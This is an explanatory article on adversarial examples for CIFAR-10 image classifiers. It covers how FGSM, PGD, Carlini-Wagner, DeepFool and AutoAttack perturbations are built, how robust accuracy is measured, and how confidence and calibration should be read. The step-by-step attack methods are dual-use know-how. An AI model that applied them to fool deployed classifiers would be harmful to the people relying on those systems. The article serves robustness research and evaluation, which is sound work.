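# What Adversarial Errors into Implausible Classes on CIFAR-10 Show about Image Classifiers

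## What does a CIFAR-10 classifier do, and what is an adversarial example?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the network labels example pictures correctly, so nobody has to write rules for telling a truck from a frog. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered very slightly so that a network mislabels it, though a person would still label it correctly. Researchers have studied adversarial examples since 2013, often using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

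Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, took the first picture of each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and altered it nine times, once for each other class, until their network gave the label they wanted. One of the ninety altered pictures shows a truck that the network labels "frog". Carlini and Wagner produced the whole set three times, each time with a different measure of how large the changes were. They report that no altered picture looks different from its original for two of the measures, but they make no such claim for the third, which counts how many pixels have changed.

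The researchers chose "frog" beforehand and searched for changes that would produce it (a targeted attack), so the picture is no evidence that trucks tend to be labelled "frog" when no target is set. Their network labelled only 80% of test pictures correctly, at a time when the best networks managed about 95%. But this weakness doesn't explain the result, because the same researchers attacked Inception v3, a much stronger network for larger photographs, and could get any label they wanted by changing each colour value by a single step out of 256.

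This is puzzling because the same network correctly labels most trucks it wasn't trained on, so something in it must respond to trucks. People who can recognise trucks also make mistakes when one is blurred or half-hidden, but they tend to call it a car or a bus. Nobody with ordinary eyesight mistakes a truck in a clear picture for a frog.

### The pictures

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour pictures, each 32×32 pixels, in ten classes of 6,000. Four classes are vehicles (airplane, automobile, ship, truck) and six are animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse). Krizhevsky made the dataset with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton and describes it on its official page, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. The training set has 50,000 pictures and the test set has 10,000, with 1,000 test pictures per class. The classes don't overlap. "Truck" covers only big trucks, "automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, and neither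 includes pickup trucks. Calling a truck an automobile therefore counts as an error, though an understandable one.

The pictures come from a larger collection that other researchers had scraped from the web. Its labels were unreliable, so the makers of CIFAR-10 paid students to relabel the pictures they selected. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, they built the dataset in 2009 to evaluate generative models, which are programs that produce pictures. It became a standard test for classifiers later.

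A computer stores each picture as a list of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255: 1,024 brightness values for red, then 1,024 for green and 1,024 for blue. Researchers usually divide these by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1. The network receives only this list, in which no number stands for a feature such as a wheel or a leg. If the network responds to wheels, it does so because some combination of the numbers tends to occur in pictures that contain them.

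### From 3,072 numbers to one label

A network turns the list into a label through a series of layers, each doing simple arithmetic on the previous layer's output. In the small network that Carlini and Wagner attacked, the first layer slides 64 filters across the picture. A filter covers a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, multiplies each colour value in the patch by a weight, and adds up the results; if the sum is negative, the layer replaces it with zero. The output is 64 maps, each showing where in the picture one filter's pattern occurs. A second layer does the same to those maps, and a pooling step shrinks the resulting maps by keeping only the largest number in each block of 2 by 2. Two more layers with 128 filters each follow, then another pooling step. The next two layers have 256 units each, and every unit takes in the whole output of the layer before. The last layer produces ten numbers,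 one per class.

These ten raw scores are the logits. Writing Z(x) for the logits that picture x produces, the network's last operation, called softmax, converts them into probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / (exp(Z(x)₁) + … + exp(Z(x)₁₀))

The ten results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, and the network's confidence is that probability. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the label depends only on which logit is largest. A change to the picture of the truck can therefore turn "truck" into "frog" by making the frog logit the largest, even if the picture doesn't resemble a frog in any ordinary sense. The network also has no output for "none of these" or for a truck with odd speckles on it.

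Training sets the network's weights. It starts from arbitrary weights, runs a batch of labelled pictures through the network, and computes a loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and changes the weight slightly in that direction. Carlini and Wagner used batches of 128 and went through the training pictures fifty times. The network can lower its loss by using any pixel pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not a person would think of that pattern as part of a truck, because nothing in the procedure refers to trucks as objects.

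A network can also lower its loss by memorising its training pictures. The network just described reached 98% accuracy on those pictures but only 80% on others. Researchers therefore judge a classifier by its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures that it labels correctly. Random guessing would score 10%. An early network that Krizhevsky lists as a baseline scored 82%, or 89% when its makers added modified copies of the pictures to the training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which collected results from a public listing of papers, reports that the best published figure is now 99.5%, or 50 mistakes in 10,000 pictures. The median entry in that listing scores 98.9%, so CIFAR-10 is close to solved by this measure.

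Clean accuracy is how often the network is right on photographs of the kind the dataset's makers collected. It does not measure its accuracy on images that are very close to those photographs but that a camera would be unlikely to produce.

### Small changes, and how to measure them

Christian Szegedy and colleagues studied those nearby pictures in the 2013 paper *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* and found that small changes to a photograph could change a network's answer, even if the network did well on new photographs. They had reasonably expected such a network to be stable, because a small change to a photograph cannot change what kind of object is in it. According to Carlini and Wagner, Szegedy's group searched for the picture closest to the original that the network would put in a different class. The pictures they found were so close to the originals that people could not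 see the difference. They could make the network give almost any label this way, and they named the results adversarial examples.

The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as "a naturally-looking input" that results from a small, well-crafted perturbation of a real one and makes the network give the wrong output. Formally, let x be a picture, y its true class, and δ the perturbation, a list of 3,072 changes added to the picture's values. The altered picture x + δ is an adversarial example if the network's label for it is not y, the size of δ is within some limit ε, called the perturbation budget, and every value in the altered picture is still a legal brightness.

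The definition assumes that y is still the right label for the altered picture. Researchers seldom ask people to check this. They choose a budget small enough that the assumption seems safe, but whether it is safe depends heavily on how they measure the size of the change.

The most common measure on CIFAR-10 is the largest change to any single value, written L∞, and the usual budget is 8/255. A pixel with red at 120, green at 64 and blue at 200 may end up with red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72 and blue from 192 to 208. Each shift is at most about 3% of the full brightness range, and the old and new colours are hard to tell apart side by side. But the budget applies to each value separately, so all 3,072 can change at once. With 17 options for each value (fewer for values near black or full brightness), the number of permitted pictures around one original has about 3,780 digits,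 and an attacker needs only one that the classifier mislabels.

The other common measure is Euclidean length, or L2, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of all 3,072 changes. The usual L2 budget is 0.5, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker could use all of it by shifting every value by a little over 2 steps out of 255, or by shifting a single value by half the range. The two budgets permit rather different pictures. If every value moves by the full 8/255, the Euclidean length is about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

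Carlini and Wagner found that an attack may need very little of this room. Over the first 1,000 test pictures, the perturbations toward a randomly chosen wrong class had an average L∞ size of 0.013, or about 3 brightness steps. When they tried all nine wrong classes for each picture and kept the hardest to reach, the average rose to 0.019, still under 5 steps. Every attack succeeded, even after they rounded the values to whole numbers to produce a valid image file. They give no separate figure for truck to frog, but the averages for the hardest classes give little reason to think that an implausible target would make an attack fail, at least for this network.

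A third measure counts the altered pixels and ignores how much each one changes. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed just one pixel out of 1,024, to any colour. On the original CIFAR-10 test pictures, this changed the label in 22.6% to 35.2% of cases, depending on which of three networks they attacked. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these measures perfectly matches human judgements of similarity. With a one-pixel change, for example, a viewer may well notice a bright dot on a truck but would hardly take the truck for something else because of it.

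Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still labels correctly when each is attacked within the budget. It is harder to measure than clean accuracy because a better attack might find adversarial examples that a weaker one missed, so any measured value is an upper limit. Defensive distillation, a training method from 2016, appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, until Carlini and Wagner applied stronger attacks to networks trained this way and succeeded every time. Bunzel relies on figures from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attack methods. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in his tables, which was trained to withstand attacks, correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.28% of pictures attacked at the 8/255 budget.

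Adversarial attacks can fool networks that choose between only two classes, which suggests that the vulnerability doesn't simply come from having ten. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) tested networks that each separated two CIFAR-10 classes. For the vast majority of pairs, an attack could produce the wrong answer on more than 80% of the pictures, including pictures from the training set.

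A network can output "frog" for an image that contains no object at all. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy started with random noise and moved it one step in the direction that raised the probability of a chosen class. On CIFAR-10, a single step always worked for "frog" and "truck". It worked on 24.7% of attempts for "airplane", the hardest class, and on an average of 75.3% across all ten classes. These images don't meet the definition of an adversarial example, because noise has no true class for the network to get wrong.

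A network cannot label nearly 10,000 unseen pictures correctly by luck, so it must have learned patterns that really do go with each class. The truck labelled "frog" shows that a tiny change can override those patterns. It doesn't show whether the change is meaningless noise that happens to disrupt the network's calculations, or whether it contains something that really is a sign of a frog in ordinary photographs. The error alone therefore doesn't establish the common view that the network is brittle and that its high score rests on something flimsier than knowledge of trucks and frogs, though that view may be right.

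## How is a picture changed so that the network names another class?

Training changes a network's weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of pictures, but most attacks keep the weights fixed and change the picture to raise the loss. The attacker needs to know how steeply a small increase in each of the picture's 3,072 values would raise or lower the loss. Those 3,072 slopes make up the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, written ∇ₓL. If the slope for one red value is 0.3, then raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.003.

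The loss is usually cross-entropy, L(x, y) = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the true class y. For a picture of a truck, the loss is about 0.01 when the network gives "truck" a probability of 99%, and 4.6 when the probability is only 1%. Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the layers, by the same method that training uses for the weights. The attacker needs a copy of the network to do this, which makes the attack white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no gradient and can only submit pictures and look at the output.

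### One step

The method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, known as the fast gradient sign method, uses the gradient once and keeps only the sign of each slope:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Every value with a positive slope goes up by ε and every one with a negative slope goes down by ε, which is the largest change the L∞ budget allows. If the loss were exactly linear in the picture, no other perturbation within the budget would raise the loss more.

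Goodfellow and his co-authors tried this on a CIFAR-10 network. It mislabelled 87.15% of the altered pictures and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. They used ε = 0.1 on pictures already rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so their ε isn't directly comparable with 8/255.

They argue that such a small step works because networks behave almost linearly. Suppose that a linear score for "frog minus truck" multiplies each of a picture's 3,072 values by a weight and adds up the results. A positive score means "frog". Each weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and one picture of a truck scores −4.

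The attacker moves each value by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign. Each move adds only 0.05 × 8/255, or about 0.0016, to the score, but all 3,072 moves together add about 4.8. The score rises to +0.8 and the label becomes "frog". In general, the score grows by ε·m·n, where ε is the size of each move, m is the average size of a weight, and n is the number of values.

Suppose the attacker tosses a coin to pick each value's direction. Every value still moves by exactly 8/255, so the perturbation is just as large by the L∞ measure and by Euclidean length. But about half of the moves add 0.0016 and the other half subtract it, so they nearly cancel. The total is zero on average, with a standard deviation of √3,072 × 0.0016, or about 0.09. For the network to classify this truck as a frog, the total from a random perturbation would have to be 46 standard deviations from the average.

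Whether the attack succeeds in this example depends on the numbers chosen. With weights of 0.04, the same attack would add only about 3.9 to the score, and the network would still classify the picture as a truck. But for weights of equal size, whatever that size is, the attack moves the score about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as far as one standard deviation of random noise.

### Random noise on real networks

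*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* makes this comparison on its 45 two-class CIFAR-10 networks. One of them separates frogs from trucks and labels 97.2% of test pictures correctly. For each of those pictures, the researchers computed the gradient once, moved the picture along it by 100 different distances, and noted the shortest distance that changed the label. At least one distance changed the label for 88.22% of the pictures.

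They then added 2,000 random perturbations to each picture that they had successfully attacked, and repeated this with larger and larger perturbations. The table gives the share of these pictures whose label changed under at least one of the 2,000. The bottom two rows show the pairs of classes with the highest and lowest share when the random perturbations were ten times as long as the attack's.

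| Classes | Same Euclidean length as the attack | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog and truck | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.23% | 8.92% |
| Dog and truck | 0% | 0.07% | 9.74% | 58.79% |
| Deer and horse | 0% | 0.06% | 0.56% | 4.73% |

For the frog and truck network, a perturbation ten times as long as the average attack changes each value by about 45 brightness steps, which is obvious noise. A small perturbation in the right direction changes the label, yet much larger random ones mostly leave it alone. The researchers call this the paradox of apparent stability.

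Even the 58.79% for dogs and trucks overstates the effect of noise, because a picture counts if just one of 2,000 random perturbations changes its label. In one example from the airplane and cat network, the perturbations were ten times as long as the attack's, and 83 of the 2,000 changed the label of a cat while 4 changed the label of an airplane. The researchers infer that the boundary between the two classes passes close to a picture in only one or a few directions. Someone who tested these networks with random noise alone would conclude that they were very stable.

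The attacks were fairly large, though. For frogs and trucks, the biggest change to any one value averaged 0.12, or about 31 brightness steps, which is nearly four times the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. An attack that uses a single gradient is crude, and a better attack would probably have found smaller perturbations. The experiment is good evidence about direction, but it doesn't measure how these networks would do at 8/255.

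Adding noise during training gave little protection either. The researchers retrained the networks for nine pairs of classes, shifting every pixel value at random by up to a tenth of the brightness range. The share of correctly labelled test pictures that they could successfully attack rose in seven of the nine pairs. For ships and trucks, it rose from 78.03% to 95.30%.

### Where the linear picture fails

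Random perturbations would change the label even less often if the networks' scores were linear. With a linear score, a random perturbation ten times as long as the shortest one that works changes the label only if its effect on the score is about 5.5 standard deviations from the average. With 2,000 tries per picture, that would happen for about 3 pictures in 100,000, whereas the frog and truck network changed its label for nearly 9 in 100. Either the network is far from linear over such distances or the crude attack overestimated the distance to the nearest boundary, and probably both.

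A network can't be linear throughout because, as the picture changes, some filters switch between zero and a positive output, and the largest number in a pooling block may come from a different place. The slopes then change too, so the gradient at the original picture is accurate only for small changes. An attacker who relies on it for the whole step may move values the wrong way.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that when only small changes to the picture were allowed, a single step often ended close to the adversarial examples that a longer search found. When larger changes were allowed, the best perturbations were less and less related to the original gradient, and some even pointed slightly against it.

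### Many small steps

The remedy is to take a small step, compute the gradient again at the new picture, and repeat. This is projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD. (The attacker is climbing, but raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.) The attack starts from a random point within the budget, and each step follows this formula:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

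Here xᵗ is the picture after t steps and α is the step size. If a step takes the picture outside the budget, the projection Π replaces it with the nearest picture within the budget.

For the L∞ budget, the projection limits each value separately. Suppose a red value starts at 120 and has to stay between 112 and 128, with a step size of 2. If the random start puts it at 125 and its slope is positive, the first step raises it to 127. The second raises it to 129, and the projection sets it back to 128. If the slope then turns negative because other parts of the picture have changed, the next step lowers it to 126. The projection also keeps every value between 0 and 255, so a value that starts at 3 can only go down by 3. For a Euclidean budget, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation. If the perturbation's length is 0.8 and the budget is 0.5, the projection multiplies every change by 0.625.

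The attack's path depends on its starting point, so one run might miss an adversarial example that another would find. Mądry and colleagues therefore restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at perturbations about as far apart as random points within the budget, but they reached nearly the same loss. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. For their hardest test on CIFAR-10, they used 20 steps of size 2 because other settings made little difference.

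### Any wrong class, or a chosen one

So far the attacker has raised the loss for the true class, which makes "truck" less likely without favouring any other label. To get "frog" in particular, the attacker lowers the loss for "frog":

- Untargeted: find the x′ within the budget that makes L(x′, truck) as large as possible.
- Targeted: find the x′ within the budget that makes L(x′, frog) as small as possible.

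Targeted PGD replaces the true class in the loss with the target class and changes the plus sign in front of α to a minus sign.

The difference matters more than it might seem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. With Zᵢ for the logit of class i and pᵢ for its probability, it is

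∇ₓL(x, y) = −(1 − p_y)·∇ₓZ_y + the sum of pᵢ·∇ₓZᵢ over all the other classes

An untargeted attack follows this gradient, so it pushes the true class's logit down and each of the other nine up in proportion to its current probability. If the network gives a picture of a truck a 1% probability of being an automobile and a 0.001% probability of being a frog, the attack gives the automobile logit a thousand times as much weight as the frog logit. The attack therefore tends toward classes to which the network already assigns a higher probability. Consistent with this, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) found in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* that untargeted attacks on networks trained to resist them reached only a few classes.

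In a targeted attack, y in the formula is "frog". At the start, p_frog is close to 0 and p_truck is close to 1, so the gradient is approximately ∇ₓZ_truck − ∇ₓZ_frog. The attacker changes the picture in the opposite direction, which raises the frog logit minus the truck logit, the score in the linear example. It makes no difference that "frog" began as one of the least likely labels.

### The smallest change that works

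PGD searches for the perturbation with the highest loss within a given budget. An attacker can instead search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. This gives a distance for each picture, and Carlini and Wagner averaged these distances.

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016, is an untargeted attack of this kind. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, describe it as a greedy search that treats the curved boundaries between classes as flat. At the current picture, the attack estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class i, where the logit of i would equal that of the true class:

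distance to class i = (Z_y − Zᵢ) / ‖∇ₓZ_y − ∇ₓZᵢ‖

DeepFool moves the picture straight to the nearest boundary, recomputes the slopes there, and repeats until the label changes. The nearest boundary usually belongs to a class that the network already ranked high. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, Mopuri and colleagues found that DeepFool almost always just swapped the network's first and second choices.

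For the linear score, one such move is enough. The list of weights has Euclidean length 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.77, so the truck lies 4 / 2.77 ≈ 1.44 from the boundary, nearly three times the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5. No change within that budget can therefore get the truck classified as a frog, although a change within the L∞ budget can.

Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen class t. It combines both aims in one quantity, which the attacker makes as small as possible while keeping every value a legal brightness:

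‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ)

The first term is the size of the perturbation. The second is a penalty that reaches zero only when the network gives the label t. A suitable g is the largest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t, with negative results set to zero. If t is "frog" with a logit of 5, and "truck" has the largest logit at 12, the penalty is 7. It falls to zero once the logit of "frog" reaches that of "truck".

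The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to success relative to keeping the perturbation small. If c is too small, the search finds a tiny perturbation, and the network still classifies the truck as a truck. If c is too large, the search succeeds but changes the picture more than necessary. The attacker therefore runs the search several times to narrow down the smallest c that works, which makes the attack slower than PGD.

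### AutoAttack

Carlini and Wagner used logits in the penalty partly because cross-entropy can mislead an attacker. When a network gives the true class a probability extremely close to 1, every term in the gradient formula is nearly zero, and a computer may round it to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the network looks robust. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 would have this effect without changing any label. Croce and Hein took a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient had vanished for almost every value and divided its logits by a constant, after which PGD began to work.

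By 2020, researchers had published many defences that looked strong under PGD and failed under a better attack. Croce and Hein proposed a fixed test that anyone could run without tuning. AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, which is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves them if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving.
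- Auto-PGD with nine target classes, on a loss that divides a difference between logits by another difference between logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves this loss unchanged, so the trick with 1,000 no longer works.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of nine target classes, much as DeepFool does for the nearest one.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries per picture and no gradients, so a network can't defeat it by hiding them.

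A picture counts toward robust accuracy only if it survives all four attacks. Results on one defended network show why the mixture is useful. The network labelled 79.28% of unaltered pictures correctly, and FAB didn't lower that figure. The two versions of Auto-PGD lowered it to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%. When a picture had to survive all four, the figure was 18.50%. On another network, the untargeted Auto-PGD left 89.48% of labels correct, while the targeted version left none correct.

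Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended networks, most of them trained on CIFAR-10, and compared the resulting robust accuracy with the figures published by the networks' makers. The new figure was lower for 48 networks, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for 8. For the other network, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its makers had used an attack that required far more computation.

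These results gave researchers a strong reason to adopt a common test. AutoAttack also took little compute and used the same settings for every network, so researchers could compare figures from different papers. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that by then listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defended networks.

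Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum, and other researchers have since found stronger attacks. Schwinn and colleagues designed a loss that encourages an untargeted attack to try more classes. Used with Auto-PGD, this loss beat the three usual ones on all 19 networks they tested, by less than 3 points on 18 of them. Talluri (2026), reviewing the field in *AUTO-ART*, reports that a later attack, Margin Decomposition, beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks.

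### Networks with standard training

Networks trained only on unaltered pictures can be fooled without any of this sophistication. PGD at 8/255 usually reduces their accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero or near zero.

Carlini and Wagner's attacks toward a random wrong class always succeeded on their network, with an average L∞ change of 0.013. The budget of 8/255 is about 0.031, so at most about 41% of the pictures could have needed a larger change than the budget allows; otherwise the average would have been higher. The share of pictures that withstand an untargeted attack within the budget should be well below 41%, because the attacker can choose whichever wrong class is easiest to reach.

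Some networks with special defences do no better. Croce and Hein attacked defended CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, and three of these networks had robust accuracies of 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%, although their makers had reported between 15% and 33%. The same three labelled between 89% and 94% of unaltered test pictures correctly.

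## How should the true class, the predicted class and the confidence be read?

Papers usually show a successful attack as a row of three pictures: the original, the perturbation and the altered picture. A caption gives the true class, the predicted class and the confidence, for example "truck" under the first picture and "frog, 99%" under the third. Each part of this before-and-after comparison means something narrower than it seems to.

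### The three pictures

The network has often labelled the original picture correctly before the attack, because many researchers attack only pictures that the network gets right. But Su and colleagues ran some of their one-pixel attacks on a noisier version of the CIFAR-10 test set, distributed by the competition website Kaggle, and didn't leave out the pictures that their networks already got wrong. The three networks mislabelled 12% to 15% of that version without any attack, so some of the wrong labels after the attack may have nothing to do with the altered pixel.

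The middle picture usually exaggerates the size of the changes. With a budget of 8/255, no value changes by more than 8 steps. If mid-grey stands for "no change", the whole perturbation lies between 120 and 136 on the brightness scale and looks like a plain grey square. Researchers therefore often multiply the changes before printing them. A factor of 16 stretches them over the full range and turns the grey square into vivid coloured static, but the layer actually added to the truck is sixteen times fainter. The picture shows which values went up and which went down, but readers can tell from it how visible the changes are only if the caption gives the factor.

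### The true class

"Truck" is the original picture's label in the dataset. The caption uses the same label for the altered picture, on the usual assumption that, in the words of Schwinn and colleagues, "the class label remains the same for human perception".

It is reasonable to assume that the original label still fits a clear picture of a truck altered within a budget of 8/255, and readers can check this by looking at the altered picture. But the original label doesn't fit every altered picture.

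### The predicted class

The network has to pick one of the ten classes because it has no output for "none of these". A person who had to label a teapot with one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes might choose "ship" without believing that the teapot was a ship. Similarly, a prediction of "frog" means only that "frog" scored higher than the other nine classes.

The predicted class may have a low probability. With ten classes, a probability just above 10% can be enough for a class to be predicted, and the minimum falls as the number of classes grows. Su and colleagues also attacked an ImageNet network with 1,000 classes, and they discuss a predicted class with a probability of only 5.53%. Their attack lowered the probability of the true class without favouring any other class, and it left no class with a high probability. A caption that gave only the predicted class would not show how low its probability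 was.

In a targeted attack, such as the one on Carlini and Wagner's truck, the attacker chooses the predicted class. To learn which classes a network tends to confuse, researchers have to count the results of untargeted attacks over many pictures. Su and colleagues' targeted attacks sometimes produced a different wrong class from the one they aimed for.

### How authors choose their examples

Authors often choose the examples in their figures because they are striking. Su and colleagues print a picture of a dog that one network assigned to each of the other nine classes, with about 100% confidence every time, after a one-pixel change. They say that such cases are rare. On the Kaggle version of the test set, one-pixel changes could move the average picture into only about two wrong classes for the same network, and the average confidence was 79%. On the original test set, where the networks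 were more accurate, targeted one-pixel attacks succeeded in only 3.6% to 6.0% of attempts. The average confidence for one-pixel attacks there was between 49% and 60%, depending on the network and the type of attack.

The dog example proves that one pixel can be enough to produce nine confident errors, but neither it nor any single picture of a truck labelled "frog, 99%" shows what usually happens.

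### What the confidence measures

The softmax formula computes the confidence from the logits. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a truck a logit of 6 for "truck", 2 for "frog" and 0 for each of the other eight classes. Then e⁶ is about 403.4, e² is about 7.4, and each of the eight zeros adds 1, so the sum is about 418.8. The probability of "truck" is 403.4 / 418.8, or about 96%.

The table shows this picture and two possible results of an attack on it. The other eight logits are 0 throughout.

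| | Truck logit | Frog logit | Probability of truck | Probability of frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 6 | 2 | 96% | 2% |
| Weaker result | 3.59 | 4.41 | 29% | 65% |
| Stronger result | 4 | 9 | 1% | 99% |

The truck logit is higher in the last row than in the row above it, but the probability of "truck" has dropped from 29% to 1%. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to all ten logits would leave every probability unchanged. When two classes are far ahead of the rest, the confidence is approximately 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g is the gap between them. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88%, and 5 gives 99.3%.

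A prediction of "frog, 99%" means that the frog logit is about 5 higher than the truck logit. A targeted attack changes the picture specifically to increase that gap, so the high confidence measures how well the attack worked and shouldn't be read as overwhelming evidence of a frog.

The confidence also depends on the overall scale of a network's logits. Halving all ten logits for the original truck image would lower the probability of "truck" from 96% to 65% without changing the predicted class. Schwinn and colleagues found large differences of this kind among 19 CIFAR-10 networks, all trained to resist attacks. Two networks had an average confidence of about 95%, two others never gave any class more than 51%, and the remaining fifteen averaged 67%. A confidence of 60% would therefore be unusual for some of these networks and ordinary for others.

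### Stopping at the boundary or going past it

An attack that searches for the smallest perturbation, such as DeepFool, stops about where the frog logit overtakes the truck logit. If both logits are 4 and the other eight are 0, "frog" and "truck" each have a probability of about 47%, with "frog" only slightly ahead. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which usually widens the gap.

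The reported confidence therefore depends heavily on the attacker's method. On the Kaggle pictures, Su and colleagues stopped a targeted search once confidence in the target class passed 50%. They compare their untargeted results on the original test set with earlier attacks on the same two types of network. Changing one pixel gave average confidences of 60% and 54%. An attack that altered about 30 pixels gave 72% and 77%, and the fast gradient sign method, which alters every pixel, gave 93% and 90%. These figures come from different experiments, so they aren't a controlled comparison, but they fit the idea that an attacker who can change more of the picture can push it further past the decision boundary.

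Once the confidence reaches 1, it no longer shows how much further the logit rises. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) altered an ImageNet photograph of an arctic fox until a network labelled it "radio" with a confidence of 1, and then kept altering it. They show three versions with top logits of about 100, 500 and 4,000, all with a confidence of 1 because a computer with limited precision rounds values close enough to 1 up to 1. No natural picture in the ImageNet validation set gave this network a logit above about 52, or above about 23 for "radio".

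Ozbulak and colleagues also made the attack stronger while keeping the confidence low. They raised the logits of two wrong classes together, so the two shared the probability and the confidence stayed near 60%. As they continued, more and more of the pictures also fooled a second network that played no part in making them, so by that measure the examples became stronger. They didn't limit the size of their perturbations, so the experiment doesn't show what is possible on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. It does show that you can't tell how strong an adversarial example is from a confidence of 60% or 100%.

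### Calibration

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into groups by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the differences, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a network labels 600 pictures with an average confidence of 98% and gets 95% of them right, and labels another 400 with an average confidence of 70% and gets 65% right. The differences are 3 and 5 points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 points.

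Networks can have very low calibration errors. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) took seven networks trained on ImageNet, retrained only the last layer of each on CIFAR-10, and found calibration errors between 0.8 and 1.8 points on ordinary test pictures. High accuracy alone doesn't guarantee good calibration, though. In another experiment, they stopped training the last layer after only 50 steps, and the network labelled 79% of pictures correctly with an average confidence of just 26%.

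A network can be well calibrated on one kind of picture and badly calibrated on another. Suppose a network labels 10,000 photographs with 99% confidence and gets 9,900 right, so that its confidence matches its accuracy. An attacker then alters those 9,900 so that the network labels all of them wrongly, again with 99% confidence. The network is still well calibrated on the original photographs. But that calibration is an average over pictures that nobody chose for their effect on the network, whereas the attacker picks, from an enormous number of pictures close to each photograph, one that the network labels wrongly with high confidence.

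An attacker can ruin a network's calibration without changing any of its predicted labels. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, did this on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. Their network labelled 88% of test pictures correctly, with an average confidence of 92%. One attack lowered the average confidence to 47%, and another raised it to 99.6%. A third lowered the confidence of correct labels and raised that of wrong ones, which increased the calibration error from 5 points to 61. None of the attacks changed the accuracy. Lowering the confidence was easier than raising it. For pictures that began near 90%, the attacks needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower the confidence by 10 points and 36.5 to raise it to 99%.

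### Can low confidence expose an attacked picture?

A filter that rejects pictures with low confidence could catch successful attacks if the network gave those pictures low confidence. Such a filter works fairly well for ordinary mistakes. In Kalita and Singh's tests of 14 public CIFAR-10 networks with standard training, a randomly chosen correctly classified test picture had higher confidence than a randomly chosen misclassified one about 92% of the time.

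They then attacked the networks with ten steps of PGD and compared clean pictures with attacked ones in the same way. The table gives the probability that a score ranks a random clean picture as more trustworthy than a random attacked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second and third scores measure how much slight edits to the picture, such as rotation or blurring, change the network's output or its last hidden layer, respectively.

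| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Stability of the output under mild edits | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Stability of the last hidden layer under mild edits | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

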